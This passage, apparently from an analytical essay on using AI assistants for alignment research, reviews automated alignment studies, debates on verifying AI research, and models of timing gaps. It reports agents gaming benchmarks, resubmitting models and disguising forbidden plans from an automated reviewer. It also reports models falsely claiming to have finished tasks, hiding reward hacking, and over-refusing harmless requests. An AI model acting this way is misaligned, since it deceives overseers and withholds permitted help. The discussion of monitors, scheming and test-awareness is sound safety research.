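| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | none submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none submitted |
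| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

Some human ideas scored zero only because they failed the capability check. Without that check, the best human results would have been 68% for deception, 23% for power seeking and 15% for prompt injection.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve and on one they never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the audits with Petri, an open-source tool. In Petri, one AI model invents situations to provoke a particular failure, and another rates the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

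All ten winning methods also lowered scores for following instructions, a side effect known as an alignment tax. For five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. A company selling a model would notice a loss that large, but the methods still passed the capability check because it reliably detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The results depended heavily on which benchmarks people chose. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to work on, its best method closed 70.9% of the distance. On two related benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, with average changes close to zero on tests they hadn't seen. An automated researcher with a poor set of benchmarks may therefore achieve impressive scores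 without making the model safer.

Even with good benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model had an audit score of 7.5, a mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to only 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so they don't claim that the safety benefit levels off as benchmark scores rise.

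### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. They wrote 30 proposals covering seven failures and had up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The people never saw a result, so they could not fix a method that made the model worse at maths or drop an idea that wasn't working. The agents tried roughly 160 methods per failure and saw a score after each one. Because the scores were noisy, the best of so many is also likely to be somewhat inflated by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

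A more informative measure is how long the agents took to overtake the best human proposal, which averaged 6.4 hours and ranged from zero for reward hacking to 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. On the four of seven failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The best human idea was therefore better at first than everything the agents had tried, even though its author had never tested it. Much of the agents' advantage seems to come from being able to try again many times.

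Starting from human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each began from one of the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made their early methods more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. This suggests that, for problems of this kind, a researcher's time is better spent on the benchmarks than on proposing methods. Human research may still be necessary, because all the agents began by reading a survey of methods that came mostly from people.

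### Cheating in the second study

A monitor examined the agents' work after each run and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). One of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became the winning method.

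The low rate is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate this kind of work, and the design probably explains part of it. The agents had no access to test examples, which removed several of the opportunities that had existed in April. But the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, made the final judgement on each suspicious case. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

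Keeping agents apart would limit the spread of cheating that Vaid observed in teams, but it may also lower their performance. In the August study, when five agents working on sycophancy could no longer see one another's results, their best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. However, this was a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than this drop.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

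In most of the August experiments, a powerful model worked on improving a much smaller one. Using AI assistants to align advanced AI will eventually require a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved partway through training). The checkpoint had received some training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

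Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Reaching nine-tenths of the released model's score with so little data is striking, but it is weak evidence that an assistant could align a much more capable system. On the capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus checkpoint 158, so the assistant was aligning a model barely more capable than itself. Sonnet 5 was also working towards the audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's production training has to prepare a model for much more than the ten failures measured there. The researchers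 did not test whether extensive further reinforcement learning would undo the improvement.

A different problem, excessive refusal, limited progress in two longer experiments. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Chen and colleagues found no sign that fixing one problem made another much worse. The agents also found methods with far better safety scores, but these made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of the 90 on the larger one.

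### What the work costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent's model at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working on one alignment failure for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960 (5 × 48 × $4), which would pay for 6.4 hours of a researcher's time. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which costs about $240.

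The $960 excludes the GPUs on which the agents trained and tested their models. If five GPUs ran throughout, they would add $720 (240 GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour). At April's rate of $22 per agent-hour, which included training, the same 240 agent-hours would cost $5,280. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different agents and experiments, but it suggests that the full cost is several times $960.

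| Work | Cost | What the figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April, nine agents for 800 agent-hours | $18,000 | Inference and training |
| April, two researchers for seven days | $16,800, assuming eight-hour days at $150 an hour | Pay only |
| August, five agents for 48 hours | $960 | Inference only |
| The same agents at April's hourly rate | $5,280 | Inference and training |
| August, human ideas for one failure | About $5,100 on average, if each took eight hours | Pay only |

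On these figures, automated research is not obviously cheaper per project than human research. In April, the agents cost slightly more than the two researchers would have at $150 an hour, but got a much better result. In August, the likely full cost of a team of agents was close to the most the human proposals would have cost. The money buys a large number of tested ideas in a few days, which would be hard to get from people at any price.

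Hardware accounts for more of the cost as the models grow. In the week-long experiments, each of the twelve agents had eight GPUs, for a total of 16,128 GPU-hours per experiment. At $3 per GPU-hour, the hardware would cost about $48,000, while inference at $4 per agent-hour would cost about $8,000, or a seventh of the total.

These prices exclude the human work that made the experiments possible. People chose the failures and benchmarks, designed the defences against cheating, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before admitting it. Later projects can reuse some of this work, but Chen and colleagues expect benchmarks to need revision as models become more capable. Checking the results takes further work, most of which AI monitors did in the August study.

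### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's published figures on AI research in general are a better guide to how agents handle ordinary work than experiments designed around a score. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

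Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are ordinary parts of AI research, and a project that needs both will often stall until a person helps, so an average success rate is a poor guide to whether an agent can complete a whole project alone.

By the earlier formula, if agents did 46% of all research work unaided, people could finish the whole at most about 1.9 times as fast. The figure for the longer tasks gives a limit of about 1.5 times. These rough limits are not forecasts for alignment research, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and a failed attempt can still save a person some time. Both are far below the speed-ups of 100 times or more that would be possible with the 99% automation Leike discusses.

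OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for two eight-hour days from the researchers in the August study, or for 25 of its agents running for 24 hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays its own costs rather than list prices, so it spends less. Still, an organisation that wanted to give every alignment researcher the same help would have to budget more for AI than many employers pay in salaries.

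### Which alignment work the results cover

The two Anthropic studies cover work in which people have already identified a failure and can measure it, and an experiment takes less than a few hours. Much practical alignment work fits this description, including reducing sycophancy and making a model harder to jailbreak. There is strong evidence that agents can find useful methods for this work, though their advantage over people is uncertain.

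They do not test how well agents can discover failures that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues note that some failures lack benchmarks because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in earlier models to measure. A rare tendency to sabotage research could be one such failure. Agents have nothing to optimise until somebody notices the problem and works out how to provoke it reliably.

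Slow experiments are another gap. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for two days, a team of five could make about five attempts in 48 hours, compared with about 160 for the August teams. The agents' strength was trying many things, so they would lose much of their advantage. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then advance more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

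The studies also provide little evidence about conceptual work, such as deciding what would justify trusting a system that can recognise tests. The weak-to-strong experiments address a version of a hard problem in which the researchers had the correct answers and could compute a score. With an actual superhuman system, nobody would have those answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that people may miss an assistant's errors in such hard-to-judge work because their own judgement is flawed. One of the tests they propose would give agents the records of a completed research project and compare how well agents and people continue it. This would be closer to ordinary research than a contest over benchmark scores, and a fairer comparison with people.

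The value of the measurable work to the assistant route depends on how much of the remaining research it makes up. In the earlier example, the direct route and the remaining research each take 1,000 researcher-years, aligning the assistant takes 300 and checking takes 200. If agents can do 30% of the research using negligible researcher time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the assistant route takes 300 + 700 + 200 = 1,200 researcher-years, more than the direct route. Agents would have to do more than half of the research for the assistant route to save any work.

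A developer that used agents only for measurable problems could do much less alignment and checking, since a commercial model might need little extra alignment and benchmarks would cover part of the checking. If aligning the assistant and checking its work took 50 researcher-years each, and people still did 700 of the original 1,000 researcher-years, the total would be 800. With 100 researcher-years of alignment and checking, the agents would save work once they could do more than a tenth of the research. That makes limited use of assistants attractive even to someone who doubts that they can ever do the conceptual work.

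## Whether the assistant's research can be checked at a bearable cost

An assistant's research is useful only if people can tell the good work from the bad, and the effort this takes is the *v* in the earlier cost test. Leike's case for using assistants assumes that *v* is small, because judging an idea is easier than coming up with one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), he called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains" and said it applies to alignment research.

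The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives an example from programming. People are poor at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can decide much more easily whether it is real. A bug usually has an effect that a programmer can observe, which helps, but a flaw in an argument that a future AI is safe may have no visible effect until the AI is in use.

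### Looking right and being right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the premise that research is easier to evaluate than to generate in the comments on Leike's 2022 forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that training an AI to produce proposals that reviewers find promising also rewards proposals that fool them. He concluded that evaluation is no easier when the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises for it.

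Wentworth supported this with a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, he expected alignment proposals that look good to a reviewer and are good to be exponentially rarer than those that merely look good, because being good is an additional and complicated requirement.

Another commenter illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. A document of 10,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of them look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picks at random from the promising ones finds a correct one with probability 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the system needs another 100 bits to get from promising proposals to correct ones. Selecting for proposals that look promising can't provide those bits, because all 2²⁰⁰ already do, so they have to come from something that favours correct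 proposals.

On these numbers, longer scrutiny helps but isn't enough. The commenter guessed that 2²⁵⁰ proposals would survive a day of Christiano's scrutiny, 2²⁰⁰ would survive a month and 2¹⁵⁰ would survive five years. Even after five years, only about one in 10¹⁵ surviving proposals would be correct.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that research is drawn at random from everything that would persuade a reader. No researcher, human or machine, works that way. Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to people, and would imply that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but wrong. He thought this was only partly true. When a review is short, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. But he expected good work to quickly become the easier option in a long review where equally well-informed critics look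 for holes.

Wentworth answered that people can inspect their own reasoning and so have grounds to trust it, while an AI might think so differently that it could fake a human-looking line of thought more easily than follow one. Christiano insisted that the quality of human evaluation had to matter, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later wrote that they differ over whether verification is generally easy. Other researchers doubted that Christiano's view is that sweeping.

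A less extreme calculation still supports part of Wentworth's concern. Leike had imagined taking the best of a million AI-generated ideas. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is correct, and reviewers accept every correct idea but also one in every 1,000 wrong ideas. From a million ideas, they would accept 100 correct ones and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted ideas would be correct. Generating ten million ideas would not change that percentage. To raise it to 90%, reviewers could accept only one in about 90,000 wrong ideas, unless the assistant produced a larger share of correct ones.

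Leike made a similar point in his reply, that reviewers can reject good ideas because an AI can produce more, but must avoid accepting bad ones. He thought people probably couldn't meet this standard without AI help, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He hoped a weaker claim would hold, that people with AI assistance are better at judging alignment proposals than at producing them.

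He also pointed out that if people cannot judge alignment proposals, the direct route has a problem too, because nobody could convince others to adopt a human researcher's correct proposal. But people do not judge a colleague's work by its content alone. They usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and a human proposal may contain honest mistakes without having been selected for looking safe when it isn't.

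Carlsmith makes the same distinction between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Part of *v* is therefore the effort needed to replace the trust people ordinarily place in one another.

### What cryptography suggests about the cost

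Wei Dai, who had compared the five scenarios in 2019, doubted that people judge informal arguments well enough for Leike's purposes. People accept arguments with hidden flaws, and those who learn to distrust their judgement and keep looking for flaws don't know when it is safe to stop. Translating an argument into mathematics only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide informally whether the mathematics captures what people care about.

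Dai's example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks a cipher has to withstand. Even after that work, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Dai suggested that if people ever learned to recognise a secure cipher reliably, producing one would be trivial compared with the work of learning to recognise it.

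If alignment had the same proportions, about 909 of the direct route's 1,000 researcher-years in the earlier example would go to learning to judge solutions and about 91 to producing them. An assistant that only produced solutions could save at most those 91 researcher-years.

Christiano had no doubt that people recognise good ciphers, and good attacks on them, more easily than they invent them. He thought that many of Dai's historical failures involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have investigated if labour had been as cheap as AI could make it. An assistant that looks for attacks would then reduce the 909 as well. This is a strong reply for ciphers, since anyone can run a proposed attack and see whether it works. Dai answered that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy, which has no such test, is perhaps the better comparison.

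Wentworth thought checking is easier in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have precise and robust definitions of the things they study, which alignment still lacked. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good definition more easily than they can devise one. Even if that is true, *v* may still be high, because recognising a good definition can take years of work and still be easier than devising one.

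### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics in this category because people have reliable methods for checking proofs. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because they have no experiments or proofs to check.

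Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on the methods available to evaluate it, so a conceptual breakthrough can still be normal science. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists thought about space and time, but it made predictions they could test. Conceptual research in this sense includes philosophy, long-range forecasting and some political debate. In alignment, it includes working out how a system might become dangerous, defining agency, and constructing the overall argument that a system is safe.

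People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual research. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people interested in the subject had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Both were honest, but onlookers still could not tell who was right. If experts disagree about which human work is good, it is unclear whose judgement an expert-level assistant should match.

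Carlsmith proposes automating the more checkable research first, then using much of it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover them with the model's help. If the physicists succeed, their method of using the model has worked on questions they could not judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them, or test forecasts against events after the training data ends.

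These experiments need a known answer, and Carlsmith admits that known answers are scarcer in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research. The plan therefore depends on whether a method that works for string theory or planted errors also works for questions about how a new kind of mind would behave. The experiments can provide evidence on this, but somebody still has to judge how far that evidence applies.

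Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an expert-level assistant without major advances in conceptual research. But he regards showing that the assistant is safe as partly a conceptual task, because people have to combine many kinds of experimental evidence into one accurate estimate of risk.

### How honest assistants could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, researchers at AISI, think this last task could defeat the whole plan. Their May 2026 paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that even if the assistants are not scheming, they could help produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

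In their account of the assistant route, the research on each new system ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the system is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps assess its successor. If the assistants fail to find an alignment method, the developer knows it has a problem, but a mistaken assessment leads it to deploy a misaligned system that it believes is safe.

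The difficulty comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. It is fuzzy if the criteria are unclear, although some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, most people can recognise a bus in a picture without being able to define one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers then helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

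Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers cannot safely observe what they most need to know. They cannot give a possibly misaligned AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests, signals inside the model or the behaviour of weaker systems. They then judge what these imply about how the AI would act if it had that chance. Even work that seems well defined involves some of this judgement. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the result.

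Scientists in other fields recover from poor judgement by trying again. In the nineteenth century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Their mistake caused no disaster in the meantime. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake might be the behaviour of a system that the developer has already deployed.

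### Why machine errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment research has the same weakness, so the comparison between the two routes depends on whether assistants make it worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect they will.

Training can make an assistant's remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose reviewers recognise nine kinds of mistake but consistently miss a tenth. Training the assistant on their approval discourages the nine but not the tenth, and even rewards the tenth if it makes the work more impressive. The assistant then makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them are the kind its reviewers miss.

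Assistants may also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, and that reviewers therefore wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name and behave accordingly. A reviewer who knew about this could easily correct it. Less obvious leaks are also possible, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues people don't notice.

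The amount of research is also a problem. More papers contain more errors, and reviewers with more papers to read will read each one less carefully. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of results also has more hidden connections among those results than one that draws on twenty. Copies of a single model add to these connections because they share weights and training, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

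The remaining reason is that the solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. An assistant might use concepts that have no human equivalent, or rely on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. No increase in *v* would let people check such an argument directly, so they would have to trust the assistant or do without the solution.

Some evidence suggests that models misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and Gray Swan's results show that later models cheat much less on ordinary tasks. An impossible task also leaves a model no way to succeed honestly. The figures are still relevant because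 some alignment problems may be impossible for the assistant that receives them.

But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They present no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss machine errors and human ones. Human researchers also write to please reviewers and share fashionable assumptions. The five reasons make it plausible that machine research is harder to check than human research, but nobody knows yet how much harder.

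The problem would get worse if assistants began to design the measures as well as optimise for them. People now choose a measure, such as the performance gap recovered, and agents try to score better on it. If an agent proposes a measure with a flaw that reviewers miss, all later work that optimises for that measure is affected by the flaw.

### When the evidence shares a flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every result in it is sound, because assessors may treat pieces of evidence as independent when all of them could fail for the same reason.

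Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. Developers give it five tests. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned one passes each test with probability 0.25. If the new model passes all five, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that it is misaligned as

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8),

where *m* is the probability that a misaligned model passes every test. If the tests are independent, *m* is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, and the chance of misalignment falls from 20% to about 0.02%.

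Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests share a fatal flaw. They might all assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. If that assumption is false, a misaligned model passes every test. Including this 10% chance, *m* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25⁵, or about 0.101, and the chance of misalignment is about 2.5%. That is roughly 100 times the figure for independent tests with the same results.

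| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if the tests are independent | Chance of misalignment with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Assistants are good at producing more tests, but here five more of the same kind would lower the risk only from 2.5% to 2.4%. One extra test that is equally strong but does not share the flaw would lower it to 0.6%. Examining the common assumption until the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.3%. A developer with limited time for checking should therefore examine what the results have in common before asking for more results.

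Accounting for connections between results is hard because the dangerous ones are those nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all indicate a new model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how training gives a model its character. Reviewers who miss the shared theory will count ten pieces of evidence when there may be little more than one. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every result that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

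Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the connections easier to trace, but people would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved. People could read the new studies, though a flaw common to the whole body of research might carry over into them.

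### Using AI to check AI

Leike's main remedy is to have AI help human reviewers. One model can look for flaws in another's work, or two models can argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. A judge who cannot assess a long argument as a whole may be able to assess the one step the two sides disagree on. People can also divide a difficult question into smaller ones and combine the answers.

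Carlsmith doubts that methods such as dividing research into small tasks and having AI systems debate it can bridge every gap in expertise. For example, he does not expect a large crowd of untrained online workers to be able to evaluate new string theory research this way. The gap would be much smaller for people reviewing the work of an expert-level assistant.

Dividing the work has drawbacks. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by Ought in which splitting coding tasks into parts was less efficient than having one person do them. Some of the smaller questions may also be nearly as hard to judge as the original. For example, an assessment might depend on how much an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new one, and experts could disagree about that even if the question were very narrow.

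Bowkis and colleagues see a deeper problem in combining the answers. Debate works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because checking the disputed step then settles the matter. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example with a possible shared flaw, a misaligned model passes each test 32.5% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25). A judge who knew this exact figure for all five tests but treated the tests as independent would put the risk at 0.09%, when the correct figure is 2.5%. Bowkis and colleagues do not think any existing method handles this satisfactorily.

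AI reviewers also share flaws with the systems they review. In Anthropic's August study, the same model did the research and made the final judgement on suspected cheating. A copy may be good at catching careless errors, but it is less likely to notice an assumption it learned in training. A model from another developer would be more independent, though probably not fully, since developers train on much of the same text.

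### Generalising from work that people can check

The alternative is to train the assistant on tasks with reliable answers and count on its performance carrying over to tasks without them. For example, an assistant might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. The two tasks seem to require similar knowledge, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the assistant becomes good at predicting the results of bad tests.

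Carlsmith proposes testing in steps whether good performance carries over from problems people can judge to problems they can't. If people can judge problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second level is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. The method fails if the model can distinguish the work people can check from the rest and behaves differently on the rest, so it depends on ruling out scheming by other means.

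Recent results suggest that transfer happens but is hard to predict. In the April study, the agents' methods for chat data transferred better to maths than to code. Carlsmith cites two experiments from 2025 with more troubling results. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Baker and colleagues trained a model against showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, but this hid its reward hacking without removing it.

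These studies also provide some support for Carlsmith's plan, because researchers discovered the surprises by experiment, and assistants could run many more experiments of the same kind. But none of the studies tested a task on which people's own judgement is systematically wrong. Models' skill at writing doesn't show that they can handle such tasks either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that writing is fuzzy but easy to judge, so people can train models on it directly. They see minimal progress so far on tasks that people judge badly.

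Training an assistant to imitate good researchers would avoid some of the pressure to please reviewers. One commenter on Leike's proposal thought imitation alone could substantially speed up alignment research without making deceptive proposals a bigger problem than they already are among people. But alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether an imitator would remain reliable on work that nobody can check.

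### How a rising checking cost would show

Reviewers' time is the obvious thing to measure. In the earlier example, people spend 200 researcher-years checking research that would have taken them 1,000 to do themselves, or one day of checking for every five days of research. Aligning the assistant takes 300 researcher-years and the research done with its help takes another 200, so if checking took 500, or one day for every two, the total would match the 1,000 needed for the direct route. A developer that records reviewers' hours for each kind of research could see where checking is approaching that limit, probably in conceptual work first.

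The hours spent on checking can be misleading. Reviewers with too much to read may skim, rely on an AI's summary or leave more of the work unread, so recorded checking time stays the same or falls while more errors get through. Other signs of overloaded review would be accepted results that later fail, reviewers who reach different verdicts on the same paper, and a shift towards research with a numerical score because it is easier to approve.

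Planting errors gives a more direct measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Suppose the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the research originally contained about 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed about ten. If a year later they again find 40 real errors but only 40 of 100 planted ones, the research contained about 100 real errors and they missed about 60, six times as many as before.

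Even this estimate is probably too low, because training on reviewers' approval tends to leave errors where reviewers don't look. A developer could lower the number by paying for more thorough checks, but skilled reviewers are scarce. The checking in the example would take 200 researcher-years, enough to keep 50 reviewers busy for four years, however quickly the assistants finished their part.

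## How the timing gap determines what an assistant is worth

The assistant route has to deliver in time as well as take less effort than the direct route. A developer can spend four years on checking only if it has four years. The time available, or timing gap, begins with the first assistant that contributes substantially to alignment research and ends with the first AI too capable for existing alignment methods. Anthropic's August study suggests that the gap may already have begun for measurable problems. When it ends depends on the pace of capabilities research, which the same assistants can change.

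### How much work fits into the gap

Suppose people keep a share *h* of alignment research, including all the checking, and assistants do the rest *s* times as fast as people would. (In the cost test, *s* was the speed-up of the research as a whole, but here it covers only the assistants' share.) What used to take a month now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* months, so the overall speed-up is

*A* = 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

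If people keep a fifth of the work and assistants do the rest ten times as fast, a month's work takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 months, so the speedup *A* is about 3.6. A 12-month gap then allows as much alignment work as about 43 months at today's pace, and a 3-month gap allows as much as about 11 months.

| People's share (*h*) | Speed of assistants (*s*) | Overall speed-up (*A*) | Work in a 12-month gap | Work in a 3-month gap |
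| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 1.8 | 22 months | 5 months |
| 20% | 10 | 3.6 | 43 months | 11 months |
| 20% | 100 | 4.8 | 58 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 | 63 months | 16 months |
| none | 10 | 10 | 120 months | 30 months |

Making the assistants 100 times as fast as people, instead of ten, adds only 15 months' worth of research to what gets done in a 12-month gap, because *A* can't exceed five while people still do a fifth of the work. Halving the people's share, with the assistants still ten times as fast, adds 20 months' worth.

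Developers already run into this limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's finding that about 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input. The report also points out that each step towards full automation brings a larger gain than the one before. In the example, cutting the people's share from 50% to 40% raises *A* from 1.8 to 2.2, while cutting it from 10% to 0% raises *A* from 5.3 to 10. Developers are therefore most tempted to stop human checking when people already do very little of it.

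The formula leaves out the time it takes to get started. If a developer needs three months to test a new assistant before relying on it, and people work alone during that time, a 12-month gap allows 3 + 9 × 3.6, or about 35 months of work. A 3-month gap allows three months of work, the same as without the assistant.

### When assistants speed up capabilities research too

So far we have assumed that the gap has a fixed length, but it shrinks if assistants speed up capabilities research. Let *G* be the gap's length in months at today's pace of capabilities research, and let *C* be the factor by which assistants speed up that research. The gap then lasts *G*/*C* months. If *G* is 24 and assistants double the pace, the gap lasts 12 months.

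In that time the developer gets *A* × *G*/*C* months of alignment work, compared with *G* without assistants. With *A* at 3.6, that is 43 months of work instead of 24. With *A* at 1.5, it is only 18, six months less than without an assistant, even though the assistant speeds up alignment work. An assistant adds alignment work before advanced AI arrives only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities (*A* > *C*).

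This condition doesn't depend on *G*. A longer gap makes a good assistant more valuable and a bad one more harmful, but it doesn't change whether an assistant is good or bad.

Alignment work can also delay the end of the gap, because better methods remain adequate for more capable systems. Carlsmith describes this as a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them improve their methods for using stronger AI safely. The safety loop can win by outpacing the capabilities loop or by giving people better ways to restrain it.

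To include this effect in the model, suppose a month of alignment work at today's pace makes existing methods adequate for as much extra capability as *k* months of capabilities research would produce. The gap then lasts *G*/(*C* − *kA*) months. With *k* at 0.25, the 12-month gap in the example stretches to about 22 months, and if *kA* reaches *C* the gap never closes. The same effect would lengthen the gap for people working without assistants to *G*/(1 − *k*), so assistants still increase the total alignment work done before the gap closes only if *A* exceeds *C*. When it does, the benefit grows quickly as *k* rises. The value of *k* is hard to estimate because an advance in alignment might cover a great deal of extra capability or none.

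### What would have happened anyway
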